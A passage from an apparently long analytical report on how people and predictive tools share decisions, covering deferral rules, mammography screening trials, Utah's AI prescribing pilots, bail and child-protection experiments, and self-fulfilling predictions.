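where $d$ now covers only the reviewer's time. For people with recorded facts $x$, the best rule defers when

$$\mathbb{E}[L(M,Y)\mid X=x]+d<\mathbb{E}[L(h(x),Y)\mid X=x].$$

If we ignore the time a decision takes, a case goes to the person whenever the person's expected loss is lower than the model's. Choosing $h$ and $r$ together matters because it lets the model specialise. For example, suppose a simple model can fit either younger or older patients well, but not both. If doctors are good at judging the older patients, the developer should fit the model to the younger ones.

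The rule for choosing which cases a person decides can use only recorded facts, because it is applied before anyone has looked at the case. At a child-protection hotline, the rule could reflect that workers usually learn something from the allegation, but not that a particular allegation is alarming. A child with a reassuring record and an alarming allegation would never reach a worker unless the agency had someone read the allegations first.

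Learning to defer requires data on each case's facts, its outcome and the person's decision, including for the kinds of cases that the model will later handle alone. Court records show what judges decided but, because of selective labels, never show that a detention was needless. An agency could get better data by having several staff members judge a random sample of old cases with known outcomes, given the same information and time they would have on the job.

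Even a rule fitted to good data can stop working once it is in use:

- The reviewers change. A rule fitted to two experienced doctors may send a new colleague cases that the model would decide better.
- They get tired. Error rates measured in a quiet hour may be too low for the end of a shift.
- They see only hard cases. The agency then gets no new evidence about how well they would decide the others. Reviewers may also forget what an ordinary case looks like, or start to expect a problem in every file.

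Sending reviewers a few randomly chosen routine cases, without marking them as routine, would help with the last problem. It would also show whether the model still does better on those cases.

### Confident mistakes about unusual people

Systems usually defer a case to a person when it is close to the decision boundary, which separates the records for which a model predicts one outcome from those for which it predicts the other. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this is reasonable where data are plentiful, because the boundary lies where people with similar records had different outcomes, so cases near it are hard to predict. But where there are hardly any past cases, the boundary may depend entirely on the model's built-in assumptions, and distance from it then indicates very little about how hard a case is to predict.

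Linear models predicted with near certainty that the IBM employee who had gone 17 years without a promotion would resign, so a rule that sends only low-confidence predictions to a person would have missed this case. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of facts.

An invented example shows what is at stake. The table gives errors per 100 cases of each kind.

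| Kind of case | Model's errors | Errors the model reports expecting | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Ambiguous | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Rare | 40 | 5 | 20 |

A rule based on the model's confidence sends only the ambiguous cases to the person, which avoids 5 errors per 100 cases sent. Sending the rare cases would avoid 20 per 100, but the rule can't identify them because the model's confidence is the same for rare and common cases.

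Suppose the agency has 1,000 cases, of which 900 are common, 80 ambiguous and 20 rare.

| Who decides | Cases for the person | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 0 | 81 |
| Person decides ambiguous cases | 80 | 77 |
| Person decides rare cases | 20 | 77 |
| Person decides both | 100 | 73 |
| Person decides everything | 1,000 | 136 |

Sending a person the 20 rare cases prevents as many errors as sending the 80 ambiguous ones, with a quarter of the work. Having the person decide every case is the worst option, because the person makes more mistakes than the model on common cases. When review time is short, the agency should rank cases by how much a person would improve the decision. Ranking them by how uncertain the model's predictions are is the same mistake as ranking people by risk when the aim is to help those who would benefit most.

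In practice, an agency wouldn't know these error rates so exactly. If the model got 8 of the 20 rare cases wrong, its true error rate on such cases could be from roughly 20% to 60%. Even for the ambiguous cases, the agency would need about 700 decisions each from the model and the person for the five-point difference to be twice its standard error. Learning to defer has the same problem, since it also minimises an average, on which 20 cases in 1,000 have very little effect.

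The recommendation to send every rare case to a person therefore rests mainly on a judgement that people handle unfamiliar cases better than the model does. That is plausible if the person can ask questions or find new facts, as a manager could by asking the IBM employee about their plans. But a reviewer who sees only the same record as the model has no experience of such people either, and may do no better.

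### Review time and rare errors

The person's error rate also depends on how many cases they get, so sending them more can make the decisions worse overall. Suppose the reviewer in the example has 200 minutes. That allows 10 minutes per case for the 20 rare cases alone, but only 2 minutes per case if the reviewer also gets the 80 ambiguous ones. If the rush raises the reviewer's error rate to 30% on rare cases and 35% on ambiguous ones, the total is 79 errors, compared with 77 when the reviewer gets only the rare cases.

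Some agencies have a person check everything the model produces instead of giving a person only selected cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error detection, in which a person looks for mistakes in the system's output, from handover, in which a person takes over where the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection works only if the mistakes are detectable, the person can spot them and there is an effective way to intervene.

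Human review can do more harm than good when a model makes few mistakes. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of a model's mistakes and wrongly changes 1% of its right answers. If the model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 40 and adds about 10. If it makes only 5, the reviewer corrects 4 and still adds about 10. This assumes the reviewer is equally alert in both cases, which is optimistic. People monitor a process badly when little happens, so errors get harder to detect as models improve and make fewer of them.

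Breast screening has this problem even without a model. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in many programmes, including Germany's, interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer visible on a mammogram, a radiologist who reads 400 mammograms a week sees about two that show cancer.

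When mistakes are this rare, it is also hard to tell whether a reviewer is good at catching them. If the model makes 5 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who approves everything is right in 995. An agency can test reviewers by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch, as long as it removes those cases before anyone acts on them.

### One reader or two in breast screening

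Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software scores could be used to choose which women need the second reader. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

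The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
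| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

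*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That is equivalent to about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, so only around one woman in eight got a second reader. Screening also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The panel regards finding most of the additional cancers as a real benefit, because they were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused trouble, so interval cancers are a better measure of whether removing a reader did harm.

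The trial is strong evidence for combining the scoring rule with the software's help in finding cancers, but it doesn't show what the scoring rule would achieve alone. That help may have made up for the lack of a second reader. A clinic that used the scores only to reduce the number of readers could get worse results.

A low score can also be wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, applied the software version from MASAI and a newer one to past mammograms. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader, who might have missed some. It gave a 10 to only 45% of interval cancers, but the original screening had missed those too, and some may not have been visible yet. The newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the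 cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers. Updating the software can therefore change who gets a second reader even if the rule stays the same.

MASAI guarded against such errors mainly by having a radiologist still look at every mammogram. England began a larger trial of AI-aided screening at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

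Screening programs can also use a score to add an examination instead of removing a reader. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, some women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI score was high got an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among similar women who didn't get the scan. A woman who wrongly gets a low score still has the usual screening, so she loses no care because of the tool's mistake. False alarms do lead to unnecessary scans.

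### Loosening review in Utah

In Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health, a treatment can reach a patient before any doctor has looked at the case. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state approved the company's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages.

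| Stage | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Second stage, 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| Third stage | Reviews a sample each week |

The pilot also limits the possible harm in other ways. It covers only adults, excludes severe acne and offers no oral medication, and the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment, so the company can't on its own loosen review beyond what the protocol allows.

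The number of patients treated does not by itself justify moving to the next stage. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate there is about a one in twenty chance of seeing no errors in 100 prescriptions. If they find none over 500 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians would have noticed an error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

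Replacing prior approval with daily review is justified if catching an error a day late does little damage. That is probably true of most acne creams but not of many heart drugs. The state should also know what the physicians changed in the first 100 prescriptions and why. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. The disagreements, fewer than 4 in 100, could be matters of taste or could include a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. Agreement is also weaker evidence than MASAI's interval cancers, because a doctor can agree with a mistaken prescription. Tracking patients' side effects and improvement would provide an independent check.

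Before moving to weekly samples, the state should work out how long sampling would take to reveal a problem. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1 in 500 has a serious error, the physician will come across one every 25 weeks on average, nearly half the length of the one-year pilot. A random sample is useful for estimating the overall error rate, but the physician should also review the case of every patient who has an unusual record or reports a problem. A software update or a new treatment is a good reason to return to full review for a while, because earlier results no longer describe the system in use.

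A draft Utah law from November 2026 would not count the later stages as meaningful review. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft excludes checks on a sample of outputs, checks after the output has reached the patient, and checks by a clinician who has too many outputs to review or too little time. Systems without meaningful review could still operate under a temporary agreement with the state, as Nolla's does.

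Utah's pilot with another company, Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence of how the system will do with another. In November 2026, a practitioner was still authorising every request, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

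The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If the board is right, checking 250 renewals as they are issued can't show whether the system is safe, because the harm would appear only later. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that the AI has to pass complex cases and those with conflicting information to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time, so a patient who knows of something unusual that the system has missed can raise it with one.

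## Whether people with predictions decide better than either alone

A radiologist using software may find more cancers than without it, but fewer than the software would find alone. Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person with a tool decides better than either would alone. An agency that must have a person decide needs only the weaker result, that its staff decide better with the tool than without it. But only complementarity shows that involving a person makes decisions more accurate than using the tool alone.

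### When two estimates are better than one

Suppose an employment caseworker and a model each estimate how many months a jobseeker will be out of work. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The caseworker's squared error averages 4, which means a typical error of about two months, and the model's averages 1. If the final estimate puts weight $w$ on the model and the rest on the caseworker, its average squared error is

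$$V(w)=4(1-w)^2+w^2.$$

This is smallest where its slope, $2w-8(1-w)$, is zero, which gives $w=0.8$ and an error of 0.8. The best mix is more accurate than the model alone, even though the caseworker's estimates are much worse, because the two sets of errors partly cancel out.

A caseworker who gives the two estimates equal weight ($w=0.5$) gets a squared error of 1.25, which is far better than the caseworker's 4 alone but worse than the tool's 1 alone. Equal weighting beats the better estimate only if the other estimate's squared error is less than three times as large.

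The gain is smaller when the caseworker and the model make the same errors. For example, if the jobseeker's record lists a qualification they don't have, both will be too optimistic. Let $c$ be the covariance of the two errors, which is the average of their product. It adds $2w(1-w)c$ to the formula, and the smallest possible error becomes $(4-c^2)/(5-2c)$.

| Covariance of errors | Best weight on the model | Error of the best mix | Error when splitting the difference |
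|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The covariance is 1 if the caseworker makes all of the model's errors and adds unrelated ones. It is then best to ignore the caseworker's estimate.

Information that only the caseworker has can restore the gain. Suppose the model uses the record perfectly, and its whole error of 1 comes from things the record omits, such as a sick parent who needs care. The caseworker reads records badly but hears about the parent in conversation, and can estimate, with a squared error of 0.25, how many months this will add. If the caseworker adjusts the model's estimate by that amount, the final error is 0.25, compared with 0.8 from the best average of two overall estimates. The caseworker's poor reading of records no longer affects the result. More training data wouldn't reduce the model's error, because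 the record doesn't mention the parent.

We should expect combining a person's judgment with a tool's prediction to work best when the person knows something relevant that the tool lacks and uses it to adjust the prediction. When both have the same information, the person needs to give the prediction about the right weight, and the possible gain is small if the person and the tool make similar errors.

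### The record from laboratory experiments

The largest review of the question, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

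Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact. The better of two noisy scores is on average a little too high, because luck helps decide which is better. But the review also found that when people alone did better than AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when AI did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone. The artefact can't explain that difference.

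Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI system's accuracy were the same for both tasks. The last column, added here for comparison, is a rough ceiling on combined accuracy. It is the share of cases in which the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were unrelated.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | At least one right |
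|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People came close to the best possible result with the birds, but they would have done better with the reviews by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation is that people who are right 55% of the time on a question with two answers have hardly any information to contribute. Both explanations may be true.

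In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, the combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this is little evidence that dividing the task helps. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. Combinations did better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, than on tasks where they chose among fixed options, as judges and caseworkers mostly do.

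Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers chose may not represent how people use AI at work. Their own criteria for including experiments probably add to this problem, because each experiment had to measure how well the AI performed alone. That is easiest when every case has a known answer and all the relevant facts are on the screen, which is also when people have the least to add.

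In a more recent review covering courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. A good answer to one doesn't settle the others, because judges may ignore an excellent tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found mixed results on whether tools predict better than judges, and at most modest effects of tools on real bail and sentencing decisions.

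### How to run the comparison in the field

Vaccaro says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that many organisations overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised experiments to correct this. Usually, staff see the score in a randomly chosen set of cases and decide the rest without it. The two sets are alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the score or from chance.

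Staff often meet the same people again, which makes trials harder to design. Grimon and Mills assigned whole households in their Colorado trial and kept a household in the same group if someone reported it again. They contrast this with a trial at another agency, where Fitzpatrick and colleagues assigned teams and days, so a family reported twice could fall into both groups and blur the comparison. The pandemic also disrupted that trial, and its results were too imprecise to show any effect on children. Occasionally researchers can use an accident in place of random assignment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county where workers got the score in some cases but not others because of a technical constraint in the case-management system.

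Bail poses a further difficulty because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show that randomization solves much of this problem. They study the choice between release without payment and cash bail. Cash bail is an error if the defendant would not have been rearrested after release without payment, and release without payment is an error if the defendant is rearrested. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group.

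| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, later rearrested | 150 | 130 |
| Released, not rearrested | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

We can't tell how many of the 250 cash bails were needless in either group. But because the groups are alike, each contains about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge with the score released 20 more of them, so 20 fewer must have got cash bail needlessly. Write $FN$ for the number released and rearrested and $TN$ for the number released and not rearrested, with subscript 1 for the group with the score and 0 for the group without. The change in total errors is

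$$(FN_1-FN_0)-(TN_1-TN_0)=(130-150)-(620-600)=-40.$$

The researcher learns that the score prevented 40 errors without ever learning how many errors there were.

A full test of complementarity would need a third group, in which the tool decides alone. Agencies can rarely allow that. Colorado law, for example, requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score, and a court usually can't let a formula set bail. But a researcher can work out what the tool would have decided in every case. The tool and the person do equally well in the cases where they agree. Some outcomes are missing for the cases where they disagree, so the researcher calculates the best and worst results the tool could have had.

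### A judge in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A fixed formula turned the assessment's scores into a recommendation, which a judge saw in a random half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases. The judge imposed it in about 25%, whether or not the recommendation was shown. Seeing the recommendation had some influence, since the judge's decisions matched it in 76% of cases when it was shown and 70% when it wasn't. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. An earlier analysis of the trial, published by Imai and colleagues in 2023, also found little overall effect on decisions.

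The recommendations alone can be compared with the judge alone in the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see them. In those cases, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and imposed cash bail on 89 for whom it recommended release. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 195 were rearrested. Following the recommendations would have avoided those 50 errors but added 145 needless cash bails, a net increase of 95 errors. We don't know what the 89 would have done if released. Even if none of them would have been rearrested, following the recommendations would have avoided only 89 errors in their cases, and so would have led to six more errors overall than the judge made.

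The real results were similar. The recommendations alone would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions and, for violent crime, significantly more errors in total. The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the data couldn't show whether the judge or the recommendations did better.

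The study shows that the formula's cut-off was too harsh if the two errors are about equally bad, but it doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Only about 5% of the defendants were later charged with or arrested for a new violent crime, so a rule of releasing everyone would seldom be wrong, and almost any system that imposes cash bail more often will look worse. The same scores with a more lenient cut-off might have matched the judge.

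Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the facts the scores were based on and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, and more of them were wrong. This result has the same weakness, and it comes from a single prompt to a model that newer ones have long surpassed.

Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants who would offend only if released from those who would offend either way. The later study's way of counting errors also misses this difference, because it counts cash bail as correct for both groups even though bail prevents no offences in the second.

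### Two trials in child protection

The Colorado trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. Seeing scores didn't change how many families the teams investigated, but it seems to have reduced hospital admissions for injuries, which were 21% lower among children whose teams could see a score (about 13 per 100 children, compared with 17).

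An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%. Both figures are well within the 95% confidence interval for the current estimate, which runs from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. Grimon and Mills rely mainly on an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about one time in 20 if the score had no effect. They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. All six became less frequent, though none of the declines was significant by itself at the 5% level.

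A fault in the tool provided a useful check. The team tried but failed to look up scores for 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, and these children fared about the same as those in the group without scores. Overall, this is fairly good evidence of a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

Teams that saw scores seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Surprisingly, they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than teams without scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Among children who weren't investigated, later harm was somewhat lower in the group with scores, which suggests that those teams missed fewer of the children in danger.

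Notes from the meetings point to a possible reason. Teams that could see a score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Staff could already look up nearly everything the model used, but doing so took time. Having the family's history summarized in a single number may have freed them to think about the allegation. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult reports, such as those whose notes contained words like "unclear".

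In recordings of Colorado hotline teams, a score visibly changed only two decisions, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with this account. But a score that directs people's attention might not leave an obvious trace in a transcript. The trial may also overestimate the benefit.

Grimon and Mills estimated how well the score alone would have done by taking the children whose teams saw no score and supposing that the 30% with the highest scores had been investigated.

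| | Score says investigate | Score says don't |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team didn't investigate | Try a range of possible benefits from a visit | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right favours the score, because it implies that the visits the score would have cancelled did no good. Even so, teams with scores did better than this best case unless visits are implausibly beneficial, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. They have reasonably strong evidence that teams did better with the score than without it, but only suggestive evidence that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

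They also asked whether the agency should have required an investigation of every child with the top score of 20. When teams worked without the tool, the top-scoring children they chose not to investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a requirement might have helped many of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so showing it had already brought most of the benefit of a requirement.

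Relying on the score alone could also have made investigations less even-handed. It would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than teams without scores did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm more. However, teams without scores investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and this gap mostly disappeared when teams saw scores. The trial included only 170 Black children, so this finding needs confirmation elsewhere.

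The other trial took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Baron and colleagues randomized access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Here, decisions did follow the scores. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment afterwards, and racial gaps did not appear to widen.

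New reports are a weaker measure of safety than hospital records. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that neighbours and teachers were reporting, so reports could fall for that reason alone. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no clear change in new reports even though hospital visits fell. The Northampton result is still encouraging, particularly because supervisors there used the score differently and children again seemed to do better.

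Earlier research on predictive tools in government was less clear. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, says the findings diverge and have low external validity, meaning that results from one place may not hold elsewhere. The two trials' results may not hold elsewhere either, since each trial took place in a single county.

### Doctors with and without AI

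In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The clinical history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions didn't on average, even though they were more accurate than most of the radiologists.

The radiologists made two mistakes that the caseworker example helps to explain. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, like someone who averages their estimate with a better forecaster's. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image and shared some errors. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI.

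In a 2025 study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a language model from OpenAI checked clinicians' notes during visits and alerted them when it detected a likely mistake. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. OpenAI and Penda ran the study themselves, and because the reviewers judged written records, better note-taking could account for some of the improvement. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they later said they felt better.

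The study had no arm in which the model treated patients alone, so it can't show whether clinicians using the model did better than the model would have alone. But the clinicians had examined the patients, whereas the model's only input was the clinicians' notes. The tool also stayed in the background unless it detected a problem, so the clinicians didn't have to weigh a second opinion in every case.

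### Why the results differ

A summary helps people more when they couldn't otherwise have taken in the material, which probably explains part of the difference between the Wisconsin judge and the Colorado teams. The Public Safety Assessment condenses only nine facts, which a judge can read in a minute. A family's history with child protection may fill many pages across several databases, and the teams had little time.

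The studies also measured different things. The Wisconsin study measured whether the judge's decision matched what the defendant would have done if released, while the Colorado study measured whether children got hurt. A team can reduce injuries by visiting families that a visit will help, even if it gets no better at predicting who is in danger. Some of the benefit in Colorado may have come from this, and the Wisconsin method would not have detected it.

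The Colorado teams discussed each report, while the judge decided alone. Teams sometimes catch mistakes that one person would miss, and a colleague may ask why the team is ignoring a score of 20. Grimon and Mills found that the score narrowed some gaps between groups of children more in larger teams, but nobody assigned team sizes at random.

The difference between the Colorado and Wisconsin results could also be due to chance. If a score has a small benefit everywhere, some trials of a few thousand cases will detect it and others won't. It would be unwise to build an elaborate theory on the difference until somebody repeats the Colorado trial.

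The laboratory and field results may differ because people in the field had more to add to the AI's prediction. People who judged hotel reviews had the same text as the AI and no special skill, whereas hotline workers had heard the allegation and the clinicians in Nairobi had met the patient. Extra information of this kind can make a person worth consulting, and the radiologists improved when they got the clinical history.

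### What stronger models change

Most of this evidence comes from tools that were about as good as the people using them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study of a much more capable system. It coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and settling on a diagnosis. On 304 very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while general physicians were right 22% of the time unaided and 36% with reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

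Nobody tested physicians with the system, but they would probably find it hard to improve on its accuracy. If their errors on the hard cases were unrelated to the system's, only the system would be right in about 53 cases out of 100, and only the physician in about 6. To do better than the system, a physician would have to overrule it in those 6 cases while accepting its answer in nearly all of the 53. The real number is probably below 6, because cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for the physician too.

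The comparison put doctors at a disadvantage in two ways. The study tested generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. More importantly, a simulated patient consists entirely of recorded facts, and a doctor at the bedside can notice things nobody has recorded, such as fear or an oddly held arm. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show how much such observations matter.

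When a model is already more accurate than a person, averaging their estimates equally does more harm as the model improves. In the caseworker example, suppose the model's squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 while the caseworker's stays at 4. The best weight on the caseworker's estimate drops from 20% to about 6%, and the best mix has an error of 0.24, barely better than the model alone. If the caseworker keeps averaging the two estimates equally, the error is 1.06, more than four times the model's. Before the model improved, equal averaging gave an error of 1.25, only 25% more than the model's.

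Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that an agency could run a careful trial, find that staff using a tool decide better than the tool alone, and then install an update that reverses the result without anyone noticing. The agency would need to repeat the trial after a large improvement in the model.

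Facts missing from the records, such as a parent's illness that a caseworker hears about, are just as useful when a better model uses the same records. But developers can often give the model those facts too. The Colorado tool doesn't use the allegation, partly for technical reasons and partly because the agency chose to limit the tool's data. A current language model could read the text of new reports. People would then have an advantage only in what they learn by visiting, asking questions or knowing the family.

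Grimon and Mills suggest instead that keeping some information out of the tool may be essential for complementarity, because it gives staff a clear role and reminds them to use their own judgement. They may be right, but complementarity isn't valuable in itself. If a tool that used the allegation made better decisions alone than teams make with a score that leaves it out, more children would be safe, even though the teams added nothing to the tool's accuracy. The trial tested only the narrower tool, so it can't show whether including the allegation would protect more children. An agency could test this by giving randomly chosen teams a version that includes it and comparing injuries among the children.

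## How decisions change later outcomes, data and skills

Even a good trial usually lasts only a year or two, but an agency may use a tool for much longer. Over that time, the agency's decisions affect people's lives, the records that later models learn from, and the habits of its staff.

A visit to a family after a call to a child-protection hotline can change the child's outcome by bringing the family help or leading to the child's removal. The visit also adds an entry to the family's file, which can raise their risk score the next time someone reports them, and it affects which outcomes anyone records.

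*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of how predictions change outcomes, contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which discharged patients will soon return. If staff follow up with high-risk patients and this works, fewer return than predicted. The other model predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the model predicts that a patient will probably die, the patient may die from the lack of treatment. The prediction is then self-fulfilling, meaning that it led to an action that caused the predicted outcome.

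### A harmful rule that looks accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all. The rule therefore withholds treatment from exactly the patients it would help.

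Here are invented survival rates for 100 patients of each kind.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

When everyone gets treatment, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a non-survivor. The survivor has the higher predicted survival in 3,500 pairs and ties in 4,600, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or 0.60. Under the new rule, 100 survive and 100 die. The survivor has the higher prediction in 4,900 of the 10,000 pairs and ties in 4,200, so the AUC is 0.70. The model ranks patients better even though 20 more die, because the gap in survival between patients with better and worse predictions has widened. Treating only the fast-growing tumours instead would have halved the number of treatments without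 any extra deaths.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting, where a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only one of two groups. The new rule does harm if it takes away a treatment that helped a group, or gives a group a treatment that makes it worse off. Whether the AUC rises is a separate question. If the hospital treats patients with a good outlook, the AUC stays the same or rises as long as the treatment harms neither group. If the hospital treats patients at high risk, it stays the same or rises as long as the treatment helps neither group. None of these conditions depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so excellent test results offer no protection.

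When the AUC changes, its meaning depends on what the hospital did before.

| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
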